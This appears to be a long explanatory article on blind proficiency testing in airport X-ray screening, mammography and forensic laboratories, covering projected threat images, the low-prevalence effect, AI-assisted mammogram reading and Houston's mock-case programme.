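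At 345 images per half-year, a screener who stayed for all four years would have seen roughly 2,760, or 1,380 from each library. If the software chose at random, the screener would have seen each picture about once or twice and each weapon about five or six times. Few people would remember a picture they had seen once two years earlier, but they might well learn what the library's bombs tend to look like, which would help them less with a bomb built to another design.

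Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This would spread the scores out again, but it would also lower the average even if no screener had become worse. To track its performance over the years, an airport would have to keep some pictures unchanged, and screeners have had the most time to learn those.

### Checking the scores against real weapons

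A reliable score can still measure the wrong skill, since a screener who is good at spotting badly inserted images would score well every time without necessarily being good at finding bombs. To check the scores' predictive validity, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to carry forbidden items through security. These are also blind cases, but the item is physically in the bag. The airport changed its testers regularly so that screeners wouldn't recognise them. After each test, the quality control team discussed the result with the screeners and used the recorded X-ray image to judge the test's difficulty.

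The comparison covered nearly 1,200 covert tests of about 470 screeners, leaving out tests in which the item was hidden on the tester's body. Screeners found the item in 79% of tests, which was lower than their hit rate for projected images. Those who did better on projected images also did better on covert tests. The statistical model took account of the type of item, the difficulty, the checkpoint and the machine, and gave a coefficient of 0.381 for each standard deviation of projected-image score. Since e^0.381 is 1.46, a screener one standard deviation above average had 1.46 times the odds of passing. (The article's text prints 1.48, which matches the coefficient in the earlier draft.)

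If a screener passes 79% of covert tests (odds of 3.76 to 1), a screener whose projected-image score is one standard deviation higher would pass 85% (about 5.5 to 1). One whose score is one standard deviation lower would pass 72% (about 2.6 to 1). That 13-point gap is useful to an airport deciding whom to train, but the difficulty of the covert test mattered far more. The odds of passing the hardest tests were only 0.12 times the odds of passing the easiest.

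Screeners' scores on projected images were associated with their covert test results but did not strictly predict them, because the scores covered the six months after the test as well as the six months before it. Screeners who failed a covert test and then discussed it with the quality control team may have done better on later images, which would make the association look weaker than it was.

Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected weapons should not be expected to find 90% of real ones, which are harder to detect on average. The scores can still rank screeners roughly correctly if the projected images are easier for all of them to a similar degree. The ranking would be less accurate if some screeners had learned to recognize the library's images, or the software's mistakes in inserting them, much better than others.

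The covert hit rate of 79% depends on how hard the testers make the tests, so it is not the share of real threats caught either. *Covert Testing*, a US Transportation Security Administration web page online in 2009, says that testers devise harder tests whenever officers start finding the old ones consistently. It adds that the tests are meant to find weaknesses in the whole system, not to judge individual officers. Police Magazine (2007) reported that when undercover agents carried fake bombs, screeners failed 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles and about 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare. The European screeners failed only 21%, but nobody can tell whether they were better at the job without knowing how well each set of testers hid the items.

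Earlier evidence on whether projected-image scores predict covert test results was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) gave TSA officers an open test of 72 simulated bag images on a tablet and found that those who did well were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. They also compared projected-image scores with covert test results. According to Buser and colleagues, they found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in a second, and concluded that the validity of the scores remained unclear. At a correlation of 0.31, one measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

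The scores may still be useful despite the missing correlation. At the European airport, screeners in the comparison averaged only 2.5 covert tests each, so an individual's covert result was mostly luck. If the American officers had similarly few, even an excellent measure would have correlated weakly with the results. The European study pooled a large number of tests and adjusted for their difficulty, so its finding of a modest link is more convincing, though it comes from a single airport. Mitroff and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the subject. In a conference poster with the same title, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2017) disclosed that two of them owned a company that assesses performance in aviation security. This is more a reason for caution about their tablet test than about their findings on projected images.

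### Bombs through shoes and guns on purses

Projected images may be easier to spot than real weapons partly because the software puts weapons in odd places. Riz à Porta and colleagues first asked nine screeners what looked wrong with the images. The most common complaints were about position. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at a 45-degree angle in an otherwise neatly packed bag. None of the screeners had noticed a clue outside the image, such as a slight delay while the software worked.

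In the main study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from one airport, and at least 12 screeners judged each image. They judged that 24% of the images contained artefacts, or visible flaws in how the software had inserted the weapon, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. The rate was 8% when the software had put the weapon in a bag or suitcase, but 65% when it had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, such as jackets and laptops, where a smuggler would be unlikely to put one because there are few places to hide it.

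The raters knew that every image contained a projected weapon, could have it outlined in red, and were looking for flaws, so the 34% figure should not be read as a recognition rate. Screeners at work have other things to attend to and may overlook many of those flaws. An implausible scene can also raise the hit rate without anyone realising that it is a test, because the weapon is in plain view. The most realistic images of bags tended to be those in which the weapon was at an awkward angle or covered by other objects.

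The mixture formula used earlier for recognised tests can show how much the unrealistic images might have inflated the scores. The average hit rate at this airport was 88%. If screeners had found every weapon in the 34% of images with a problem, their hit rate on the remaining images would have been

(0.88 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.82

If the screeners missed some of the unrealistic images, their hit rate on the realistic ones must have been higher than 82%. Poor realism therefore added at most about six points to the average, if the raters sorted the images correctly. The 82% minimum is close to the 79% that Buser and colleagues found for covert tests, although the two studies may not have used the same airport.

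Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that the flaws train screeners to look for floating objects, which won't help them find a real bomb. They suggest projecting more weapons into bags and fewer into trays, while keeping some in trays so that screeners don't stop checking them. Another solution is to show complete pictures of packed bags, as the hold luggage system did, and to remove any that look wrong beforehand. This only works where screeners can't see the actual bags, because otherwise they would easily notice that the suitcase on the screen was not the one on the belt.

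### The missing false alarms

The scores at the European airport did not include a false alarm rate, so Buser and colleagues could not tell from them whether a screener was simply pressing the button more often. The software recorded the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, but many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out, and the researchers could not tell these correct rejections from false alarms.

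Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the ability to see a weapon from the readiness to report one. Its best-known measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Buser's laboratory experiment with screeners favoured a variant for X-ray images, in which the false alarm term counts for about 0.6 as much. By that measure, a screener with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% is as capable as one with 95% and 15%. The second would rank higher on projected-image scores but would stop three times as many harmless bags.

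Buser's draft argues that the hit rate is enough for security alone, because a bomb found through excessive caution is still found. For training, it also matters why a screener misses a bomb, because someone who can't recognise its parts needs different help from someone who notices them but hesitates to hold up the queue.

The lack of a false alarm rate also limits what researchers can learn from projected images. In another study by Buser, which lasted four months, screeners in a remote room could check images for up to 60 minutes at a stretch instead of the usual 20. When they were checking many images per minute, their hit rate fell the longer they worked, and they also rejected fewer bags. They seem to have become more reluctant to stop bags rather than worse at seeing weapons, but this can't be confirmed without a false alarm rate. Complete pictures of packed bags would also help here,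 because the software could show bags without weapons and count how often screeners reject them.

### When the message rules out a test

After a few years, the feedback may lead screeners to treat a message that no weapon was added as a sign that the bag is safe. Nearly every weapon they find is a projection, and when this message appears, the suspicious object is almost always harmless. But a real weapon is slightly more likely once the software has ruled out a test than it was before. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through projection may wrongly assume that a bag without a projected weapon contains no threat, though they don't measure how often this happens.

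Staff who search bags by hand get no practice from the software, because a projected weapon exists only on the X-ray screen. Only covert tests give them something to find. These tests can also show how well staff pat down passengers, and *Covert testing at airports* (Wetter, Hardmeier and Hofer, 2008) recommends them for teaching staff how to react in dangerous situations. Covert tests would have to be fairly frequent to change what screeners expect after the message appears. At the European airport, X-ray screeners saw an average of 345 projected weapons every six months, but those in the covert-test comparison averaged only two or three tests with a real item in a bag over the four years.

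## Known cancers slipped into routine mammogram reading

In breast cancer screening, radiologists look at X-rays of women without symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. About three to five in every 1,000 of these women have cancer, and a radiologist who overlooks a cancer may not learn of it for years, if ever. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at a Boston hospital by adding 100 complete cases to their normal workload. Half the cases came from women with cancer and half from healthy women, so the researchers could measure the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate, which airports can't do with projected weapons.

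### Fifty cancers in nine months

The images came from real patients, but the researchers gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth and patient number, and a matching medical history. Biopsies had confirmed the 50 cancers. Some of the cancer patients' mammograms were taken a year or two before diagnosis, and a radiologist had read them as normal, although the tumour was visible in hindsight. The 50 healthy women had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years after their mammograms.

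Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part. They normally read screening mammograms in batches, hours or days after the women had gone home, so an invented patient didn't have to appear in person. Over nine months, the researchers added each case to the workload once, and whichever radiologist was reading that batch assessed it. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was a test, but one who passed a cancer as normal was not told. None of them reported recognising an inserted case.

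Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory, in a single session of about three hours. This time they knew they were taking part in a study.

| | Clinic (blind) | Laboratory (open) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was much larger than chance would explain, but the difference in false alarms was not.

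The 30% applies only to the Boston cases, which were probably harder than average because they included tumours that someone had previously overlooked. In ordinary screening, radiologists missed 13% of cancers and wrongly flagged 11% of healthy women, according to BCSC's *Screening Mammography Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate 2007-2013*, which covers 1.7 million American examinations.

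### What the same images rule out

Evans and colleagues used the same 100 cases in the clinic and the laboratory, so a gap between the results could not be due to one set of mammograms being harder. The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were possible to see. However, a group of six would often find a cancer that one reader missed, even in the same setting, so the average miss rates are better evidence of a difference between the clinic and the laboratory.

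The six laboratory readers had done only 41% of the blind readings, and the other eight radiologists had done the rest. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the six readers' own results, though this comparison used fewer cases.

The clinic and the laboratory also differed in more than the rarity of cancer. The laboratory readers knew that someone would mark their answers, and they read the cases in one sitting at under two minutes each. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, because radiologists should care more about patients they believe to be real. But the readers may have taken more care in the laboratory because they knew they were being tested, and the experiment can't separate this reactivity from the effect of rarity.

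A cleaner design, with cancer equally common in the clinic and the laboratory, would have been hard to run. Radiologists would immediately notice if half the women in their clinic had cancer. Making cancer as rare in the laboratory as in the clinic would have required thousands of healthy mammograms and people willing to read them.

### How rarity moves the threshold

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first drew wide attention to the prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare.

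Suppose we can put a number on how suspicious each mammogram looks to a radiologist. Healthy cases average 0 and cancers average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The radiologist recalls every woman whose number is above some threshold. Here is what happens at two thresholds if 50 of 10,000 women have cancer.

| | Threshold of 1.0 | Threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% |
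| False alarm rate | 16% | 7% |
| Cancers found | 42 | 35 |
| Cancers missed | 8 | 15 |
| Healthy women recalled | about 1,580 | about 665 |

The radiologist is equally good at telling cancers from healthy cases in both columns (d′ is 2). With the higher threshold, the radiologist recalls over 900 fewer healthy women but misses seven more cancers.

It can be reasonable to raise the threshold when cancer is rare. In this model, a suspicion score of x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a healthy woman, so a score of 1.5 is about 2.7 times as likely. If half of all cases are cancers, a woman with that score has a 73% chance of having cancer. If only 0.5% are, there are 199 healthy women for each one with cancer, so the odds are 2.7 to 199 and her chance is a little over 1%. Recalling her still makes sense if missing a cancer is more than about 73 times as bad as a false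 alarm.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people substantially raised their threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The average shift in threshold may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was also larger in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right, and radiologists seldom find out that quickly.

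In most of these experiments, people knew in both conditions that they were being tested, so reactivity can't explain the shift. Rarity therefore probably caused part of the gap in Boston. But a lower threshold raises hits and false alarms together, and the Boston hits rose by more than a lower threshold alone would produce. The d′ was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. If the radiologists had only lowered their threshold until they wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases, they would have found about 77% of the cancers, but they found 88%. Extra care in the laboratory could explain the rest of the gap, but so could chance, because the clinic figures come from only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases.

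### Radiologists compared with their own clinical records

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms that they had already read in the clinic. Unlike Evans and colleagues, they found that radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory. The radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic.

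Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that one reason for the earlier study's result is that its radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues gave readers the same information in the test as they had at work, except in one condition where earlier mammograms were deliberately withheld. Ten readers in New South Wales each reread 200 of their own past cases. Hit rates tended to be higher in the test than at work, but not significantly so.

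The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases could have produced that rise. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had found at work and ten they had missed, which fixes the clinical hit rate at about 50%. Readers normally find well over half of cancers, so almost any second attempt would look like an improvement. Five other readers read one of these sets twice under the same test conditions, and their median hit rate was 70% both times.

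On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between readers' test decisions and their own clinical decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they couldn't. For the five readers who took the same test twice, agreement between their two attempts was 0.77. Moving from the clinic to a test therefore added little to readers' usual inconsistency.

A test might still fail to identify the weaker radiologists. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study by Rutter and Taplin in which 27 American radiologists read a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Those who cleared more healthy women in the test also tended to do so at work, with a correlation of 0.41. There was no evidence of a correlation between the share of cancers they found in the test and the share they found at work. As with the covert tests of airport screeners, there may have been too few cancers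 per radiologist to reveal a real relationship.

### How many cancers to insert

AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured* quotes Diana Miglioretti as saying that American guidelines require only 480 examinations a year, so some radiologists would see about two cancers. Specialists in other countries read 2,500 to 5,000 examinations. Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, found that one year of routine reading at an American practice was enough to show that a radiologist's recall rate was adequate, but not that their cancer detection rate was. Blind cases could fill this gap, but inserting enough to judge one radiologist also makes cancer more common among the mammograms they read.

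If a tester inserts 50 cancers in a year and the radiologist misses 30% of them, the 95% margin of error on that miss rate is still about 13 percentage points either way. For a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 25 of them with cancer, the insertions would triple the prevalence from 0.5% to 1.5%. For one who reads 480, they would raise it to about 10%. The tester could keep the prevalence at 0.5% by adding 199 healthy cases for every inserted cancer, but those 9,950 extra mammograms would take the first radiologist two years to read and the second about 20.

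Evans and colleagues avoided most of the problem by treating the whole practice as a single reader. Each radiologist saw only three or four of the inserted cancers on average, far too few for an individual score. Even so, the insertions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, a change the researchers considered too small to matter. A rough calculation mostly supports them. If the threshold follows the logarithm of the odds of cancer, the rise from 0.3% to 1% would shift it about a quarter as much as a rise from 1% to 50%. Even if rarity caused the whole difference in miss rates between clinic and laboratory, the radiologists would have missed about 36% of cancers without the insertions, instead of 30%. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship with prevalence itself, which would make the effect smaller still, but few of the experiments they pooled had a prevalence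 below 1%.

Planted targets can also change what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched screens of letters for a rare T or O, and the researchers planted extra targets among the ordinary trials. In one experiment, 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. On the ordinary trials, the hit rate for that letter rose from 71% to 79%. The hit rate for the other letter rose by three points, which was within chance. The hit rate for the common letter rose even when nothing distinguished the planted trials from the rest. If mammograms work the same way, a tester who inserts mostly one kind of tumour could make radiologists better at finding that kind and learn little about how well they find the others.

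Airports welcome that extra vigilance, but the evidence on breast screening is discouraging. Sarah Lewis and colleagues found no benefit from adding known cancers to radiologists' cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Priming doesn't work for mammograms, study finds*. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), planted cancers improved detection no more than having two people read each case.

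### Reading with AI

AI software can also change how rare cancer is among the mammograms a radiologist reads. Some clinics use it to set aside the mammograms least likely to show cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, a co-author of the Boston experiment, calculated the effect in an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported. If 0.4% of women have cancer and the software removes half of the mammograms, the prevalence among the rest rises only to 0.8%. Wolfe was concerned that radiologists might think it is much higher and behave accordingly.

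A reassuring result from the software could have the opposite effect, because it gives the radiologist reason to think cancer is unlikely. In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, ten readers interpreted mammograms with and without AI. In one healthy case, six of them marked a suspicious area without AI and only two did with it (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Eye tracking showed that the readers searched differently only when the software was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) warned that a "clean" AI result may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer. Eye movements alone can't show whether readers have raised their threshold or trust the software.

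The software has no prevalence effect, since a fixed program gives the same image the same score however many of the other images show cancer. Its hit and false alarm rates could therefore carry over from a cancer-enriched test set to screening if the cases are similar, but the consequences of those rates still depend on prevalence. In a large screening group described by Diagnostic Imaging (September 2025), AI alone would have recalled 14% of women at one setting, compared with 7.2% for radiologists. The difference is 68 more recalls per 1,000 women, nearly all of them healthy. At least 99.8% of the women the software cleared were free of cancer, compared with the 99.5% that would result from clearing every woman at a prevalence of 0.5%.

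Results for radiologists working with AI have carried over only partly to live screening. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reported that AI made radiologists more accurate without slowing them down. Wolfe, commenting on this study, called the improvement "modest", noted that the cases were enriched with cancers, and asked for a trial at normal prevalence. In live screening, the Swedish MASAI trial found that AI reduced radiologists' workload. But AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit when a single radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States. In another study, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (21 July 2026), an AI workflow mainly helped general radiologists and did not significantly change cancer detection for breast specialists.

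These studies differ in their software, their readers and the number of cancers they included, so enrichment may not be the reason for the weaker results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review, excluded data sets with more than 10% cancers unless the results had been reweighted to normal prevalence. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases but can't undo a change in how the radiologists read them. For a more direct check, the MASAI team plans to run the same software on mammograms from the control group, whose radiologists worked without it, Kristina Lång told AuntMinnieEurope in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The team can then compare how radiologists read low-risk and high-risk cases with and without seeing the software's assessment, all at the normal prevalence of cancer.

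## Mock evidence in forensic and drug-testing laboratories

In 1981, chemists at the US Centers for Disease Control tested 13 laboratories that checked urine for drugs. The laboratories worked for 262 methadone clinics, which needed to know whether their patients were taking the methadone and staying off heroin. The chemists sent hundreds of samples with known contents, some as open tests and some disguised as patients' urine. Hansen, Caudill and Boone published the results in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs’ Efficiency* (1986), the laboratories were right about 98% of the open samples on average but only 69% of the blind ones. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 100% on the open samples and from 11% to 100% on the blind ones. Six laboratories did acceptable work on methadone, and no more than two did on cocaine, codeine, morphine, amphetamines or barbiturates.

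Preparation probably explains part of the gap. A California health official told the newspaper that a laboratory with an outstanding chemist will give the open tests to that chemist. Harder blind samples are a less likely explanation, because a national study in 1977 had found a similar pattern when laboratories received identical samples in both open and blind tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) note in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that laboratories in that study more often missed substances that were present, and reported substances that were not, when the tests were blind.

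By 1986, a former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration who co-owned a drug-abuse consulting firm was arguing that the 1981 results no longer described the industry. Boone agreed that laboratories had improved but expected them to still do worse on blind samples. A pilot study soon supported him. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988), 50 commercial laboratories apparently missed more drugs in blind samples than in open ones, although all had volunteered.

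### Why a national DNA programme did not go ahead

A 1994 law required the US National Institute of Justice to report to Congress on blind tests for DNA laboratories. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001) describes a trial to find out whether such tests were feasible. One laboratory recognised that its case, one of the first ten, was a mock. Two cases were never finished, one because of a backlog and the other because of a misunderstanding with the police. In five later cases, the evidence was a pair of trousers stained with the blood of both a supposed victim and a supposed attacker, so the laboratory had to decide which stains to analyse. All the returned results were accurate.

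Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that a blind test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an open one. One blind test a year for each of about 150 laboratories would have cost between $220,000 and $1.51 million, or roughly $1,500 to $10,000 per test.

A panel of twenty advisers disagreed about whether blind testing was worth the cost. Some saw little evidence of a serious problem in DNA laboratories and feared that blind tests would take money from existing checks. Others argued that open tests cover only the chemical analysis, while blind tests also cover how a laboratory handles evidence and chooses what to analyse. Members also worried about entering invented people in the national DNA database and asking police officers to deceive laboratories. The panel recommended postponing the programme.

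Many of them preferred random reanalysis, in which outside experts re-examine real cases that the courts have finished with. This would be simpler, and more than 90% of the laboratories surveyed kept the original specimen, the extracted DNA or both. Peterson and Gaensslen thought it could provide almost the same information. However, the outside experts wouldn't know the right answer either. If they misread a sample in the same way as the original laboratory, their agreement would look like proof that the first result was right.

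### How Houston builds a mock case

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police but has its own board of directors, began its own blind tests in September 2015. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes how the center rose from a notorious failure of justice to become a model for other laboratories. In December 2015, the center announced that analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether they were working on a real case or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

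The centre's Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, prepares the cases. Its staff first study real evidence submissions, including their packaging, the usual offences and the wording of requests. They then obtain an incident number from the police records system, take a name and date of birth from a website that generates false identities, and choose a Houston address from an online map.

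Staff make the mock evidence differently for each laboratory section. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the supplier's label and seal the tubes in an ordinary police kit. Mock drug cases often contain street drugs that the police were about to destroy. To make fingerprint evidence, staff volunteers handle cans, tools or phones. Five sets of staff fingerprints are in the local database under false names, so a search can lead to a "suspect".

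The package then goes to the police property room, where, like real evidence, it gets a barcode and usually waits until someone requests an analysis. The request is made in the name of a real officer, with that officer's permission. The Quality Division tells the officer about each request, because an analyst might call with a question and an officer who had never heard of the case would reveal the test. The division or the section's management then compares the analyst's report with the expected answer. By 2018 the centre was aiming for blind cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly work.

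Analysts who suspect that a case is a test can report it and explain why. They win a Starbucks gift card if they are right and pay $1 if they are wrong. The centre wanted to learn which mistakes gave its tests away, but the reward also made analysts more alert to possible tests.

Keeping the invented people out of state and national databases limits what the tests can cover. The fingerprint cases involve only property and other nonviolent crimes, because examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. Each DNA sample comes from a single person, so it can't test how well analysts separate a mixture of several people's DNA.

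### What gave tests away

From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the centre submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time and recognised 51 (5.7%) as tests. Forty of the completed samples were checks in which a second firearms examiner worked without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. The table excludes these checks because the second examiners knew about the arrangement. Without them, the recognition rate is 5.9%.

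| Section | Completed | Recognised | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Apart from the neat handwriting and the oddly held crowbar, most of the clues came from the testers' shortcuts. They submitted several blood kits with consecutive case numbers, and the kits ended up in the same batch. Two drug analysts who sat near each other received portions of the same sample and noticed that their chemical readings were almost identical. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. In one fingerprint case, the record of who had handled the item listed the Quality Division.

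The testers began writing messily or with the wrong hand, giving similar drug samples to analysts who sat apart, and using guns that the police were about to destroy. Hundl and colleagues were troubled by how often they had to imitate careless paperwork and packaging to make a case convincing, and concluded that such errors are far too common in real evidence.

Another firearms examiner suspected that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar". She was right, but she had never examined that gun. Lucky guesses like hers can inflate the recognition rate. Hundl and colleagues don't report how many real cases analysts mistook for tests, which would help show how much of the recognition was guesswork.

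### How everyone passed

Hundl and colleagues class all 901 results as satisfactory. Because nobody failed any test, the mixture formula gives a pass rate of 100% on the unrecognised samples, whatever the recognition rate. Recognition therefore does little to weaken this result, but the definition of "satisfactory" needs closer examination.

In one case, an analyst extracted only part of a phone's text messages. In another, an officer ticked a box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, but the supervisor and the analyst both missed it and went ahead with the drug analysis, which voided the fingerprint request. The centre changed its procedures after each case but didn't count either as a failure. If both were failures and the analysts had recognised neither as a test, the pass rate on unrecognised samples would be 848 out of 850, or 99.8%.

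The scoring of fingerprint searches is also lenient. If the database software fails to list the person who left the print, the result counts as satisfactory because the examiner had no chance to choose the right name. This is fair to the examiner, but a test of the whole process would count it as a miss, because in a real case the police would still have no suspect.

Sometimes the testers' expected answer was wrong. An analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, and the Quality Division found that it had itself contaminated the sample. Another time, it submitted a cigarette with too little of the drug PCP for the analyst to detect. Because a test sample may not contain what the tester intended, somebody has to determine whether the analyst or the tester caused an unexpected result, and a laboratory that tests itself may prefer to blame the tester.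 In the PCP case, a supervisor checked by analysing the samples again.

### Blood alcohol results

A blood alcohol test produces a number, so a blind case can show how far off a result was as well as whether it passed. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, Moral, Hundl and colleagues (2019) analysed 317 blind cases submitted between September 2015 and July 2018. The laboratory correctly found no alcohol in the 89 samples that contained none. The other 228 each had one of five target concentrations, measured in grams per 100 millilitres.

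| Target | Average reported | Range reported | Average difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.073–0.078 | −6.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.144 | 0.140–0.148 | −4.0% |
| 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.155–0.160 | −1.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.192–0.200 | −2.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.242–0.258 | −0.4% |

A result is satisfactory if the target lies within the laboratory's margin of uncertainty, which was about 9% either way. The lowest reading for the 0.08 samples was 0.073, and the target was only just within its margin.

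The average was below the target at every concentration. The largest shortfall was at 0.08, the legal limit for driving in Texas, and every sample at that concentration tested below the limit. If real blood gives the same results, the laboratory would report a driver exactly at the limit as under it. A simple count of passes would not have shown this shortfall. Moral and colleagues found no significant differences among eight analysts, three instruments and two pipettes, and judged that very little alcohol had evaporated or broken down. The shortfall therefore doesn't seem to come from one careless analyst or a faulty machine.

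### Inconclusive answers about guns

A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Some, such as the number of grooves on a bullet, are common to many guns of the same type, while finer scratches may be unique to one gun. An examiner comparing two items can report an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result.

*Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 blind cases that the Houston centre completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Eleven examiners made 570 determinations, with two examiners agreeing on each. The testers marked many of the bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners couldn't see, to keep track of which gun had fired them. Some bullets had no ink or lost it during the examination, so the correct answer to 12 comparisons was unknown. In another 29 determinations, the examiners correctly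 said that fragments and other items were unfit for comparison. The remaining 529 comparisons had a known correct answer.

| True answer | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 | 0 | 143 |

The examiners never attributed items from different guns to the same gun, or items from the same gun to different guns. But they reached no conclusion in 31% of the same-gun comparisons and 74% of the different-gun comparisons, so how well they did depends on how one counts those answers.

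| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors, same gun | Errors, different guns | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 0 of 386 | 0 of 143 | 0% |
| Leave them out | 0 of 267 | 0 of 37 | 0% |
| Count them as errors | 119 of 386 (31%) | 106 of 143 (74%) | 43% |

The Houston laboratory and the examiners' professional association both accept inconclusive answers. A bullet can lose its marks when it hits something, and an examiner who had to choose anyway would sometimes accuse the wrong person. *Blind testing in firearms* compares an inconclusive result to a detection limit in toxicology, the amount below which a method can't reliably find a drug. The testers also deliberately chose difficult items. Four cases used Glock pistols, whose barrels mark bullets poorly.

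The objection to not counting "inconclusive" as an error is that an examiner who always gave that answer would have a perfect record. In one Houston case, the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive, while the second correctly said that the same gun had fired both. After discussing it, they settled on inconclusive. The section manager found the bullets too stretched and distorted for a firm answer and approved the result. That may well have been sound judgement, but the laboratory's score would have been the same if the first examiner had simply been too timid.

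It would be fairer for experts to decide before the test whether each pair of items has enough usable marks, and to count an inconclusive answer as an error only for pairs that do. The Houston managers usually had some idea of which items would leave examiners unable to reach a conclusion, but they didn't consistently write it down, so nobody can now calculate this error rate. It should be between 0% and 43%. *Blind testing in firearms* acknowledges that an inconclusive answer can indicate a form of error and needs examining.

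In these tests, an inconclusive answer was also evidence that the guns were different, especially for cartridge cases. Examiners comparing cartridge cases answered "inconclusive" in 47 of 71 different-gun comparisons (66%) but only 10 of 194 same-gun comparisons (5%), so the answer was about 13 times as likely when the guns were different. With bullets the rates were 82% and 57%, a ratio of only 1.4. A jury that hears "inconclusive" about cartridge cases may treat it as no evidence either way, although in these tests it would have helped an innocent defendant. The exact ratio might not hold in live work, where the guns and ammunition are different.

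Examiners hesitate to eliminate a gun because they need more proof for an elimination than for an identification. Differences in the fine marks may come from a change of ammunition or damage to the gun. With bullets, the Houston examiners reported an elimination only when the broader features differed.

### Error rates for courts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a scientific technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit evidence based on it. That rate is unknown for many forensic methods. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that no one can quantify the weight of forensic evidence without knowing how often the process gives a wrong answer, and presents the Houston programme as a way to find out.

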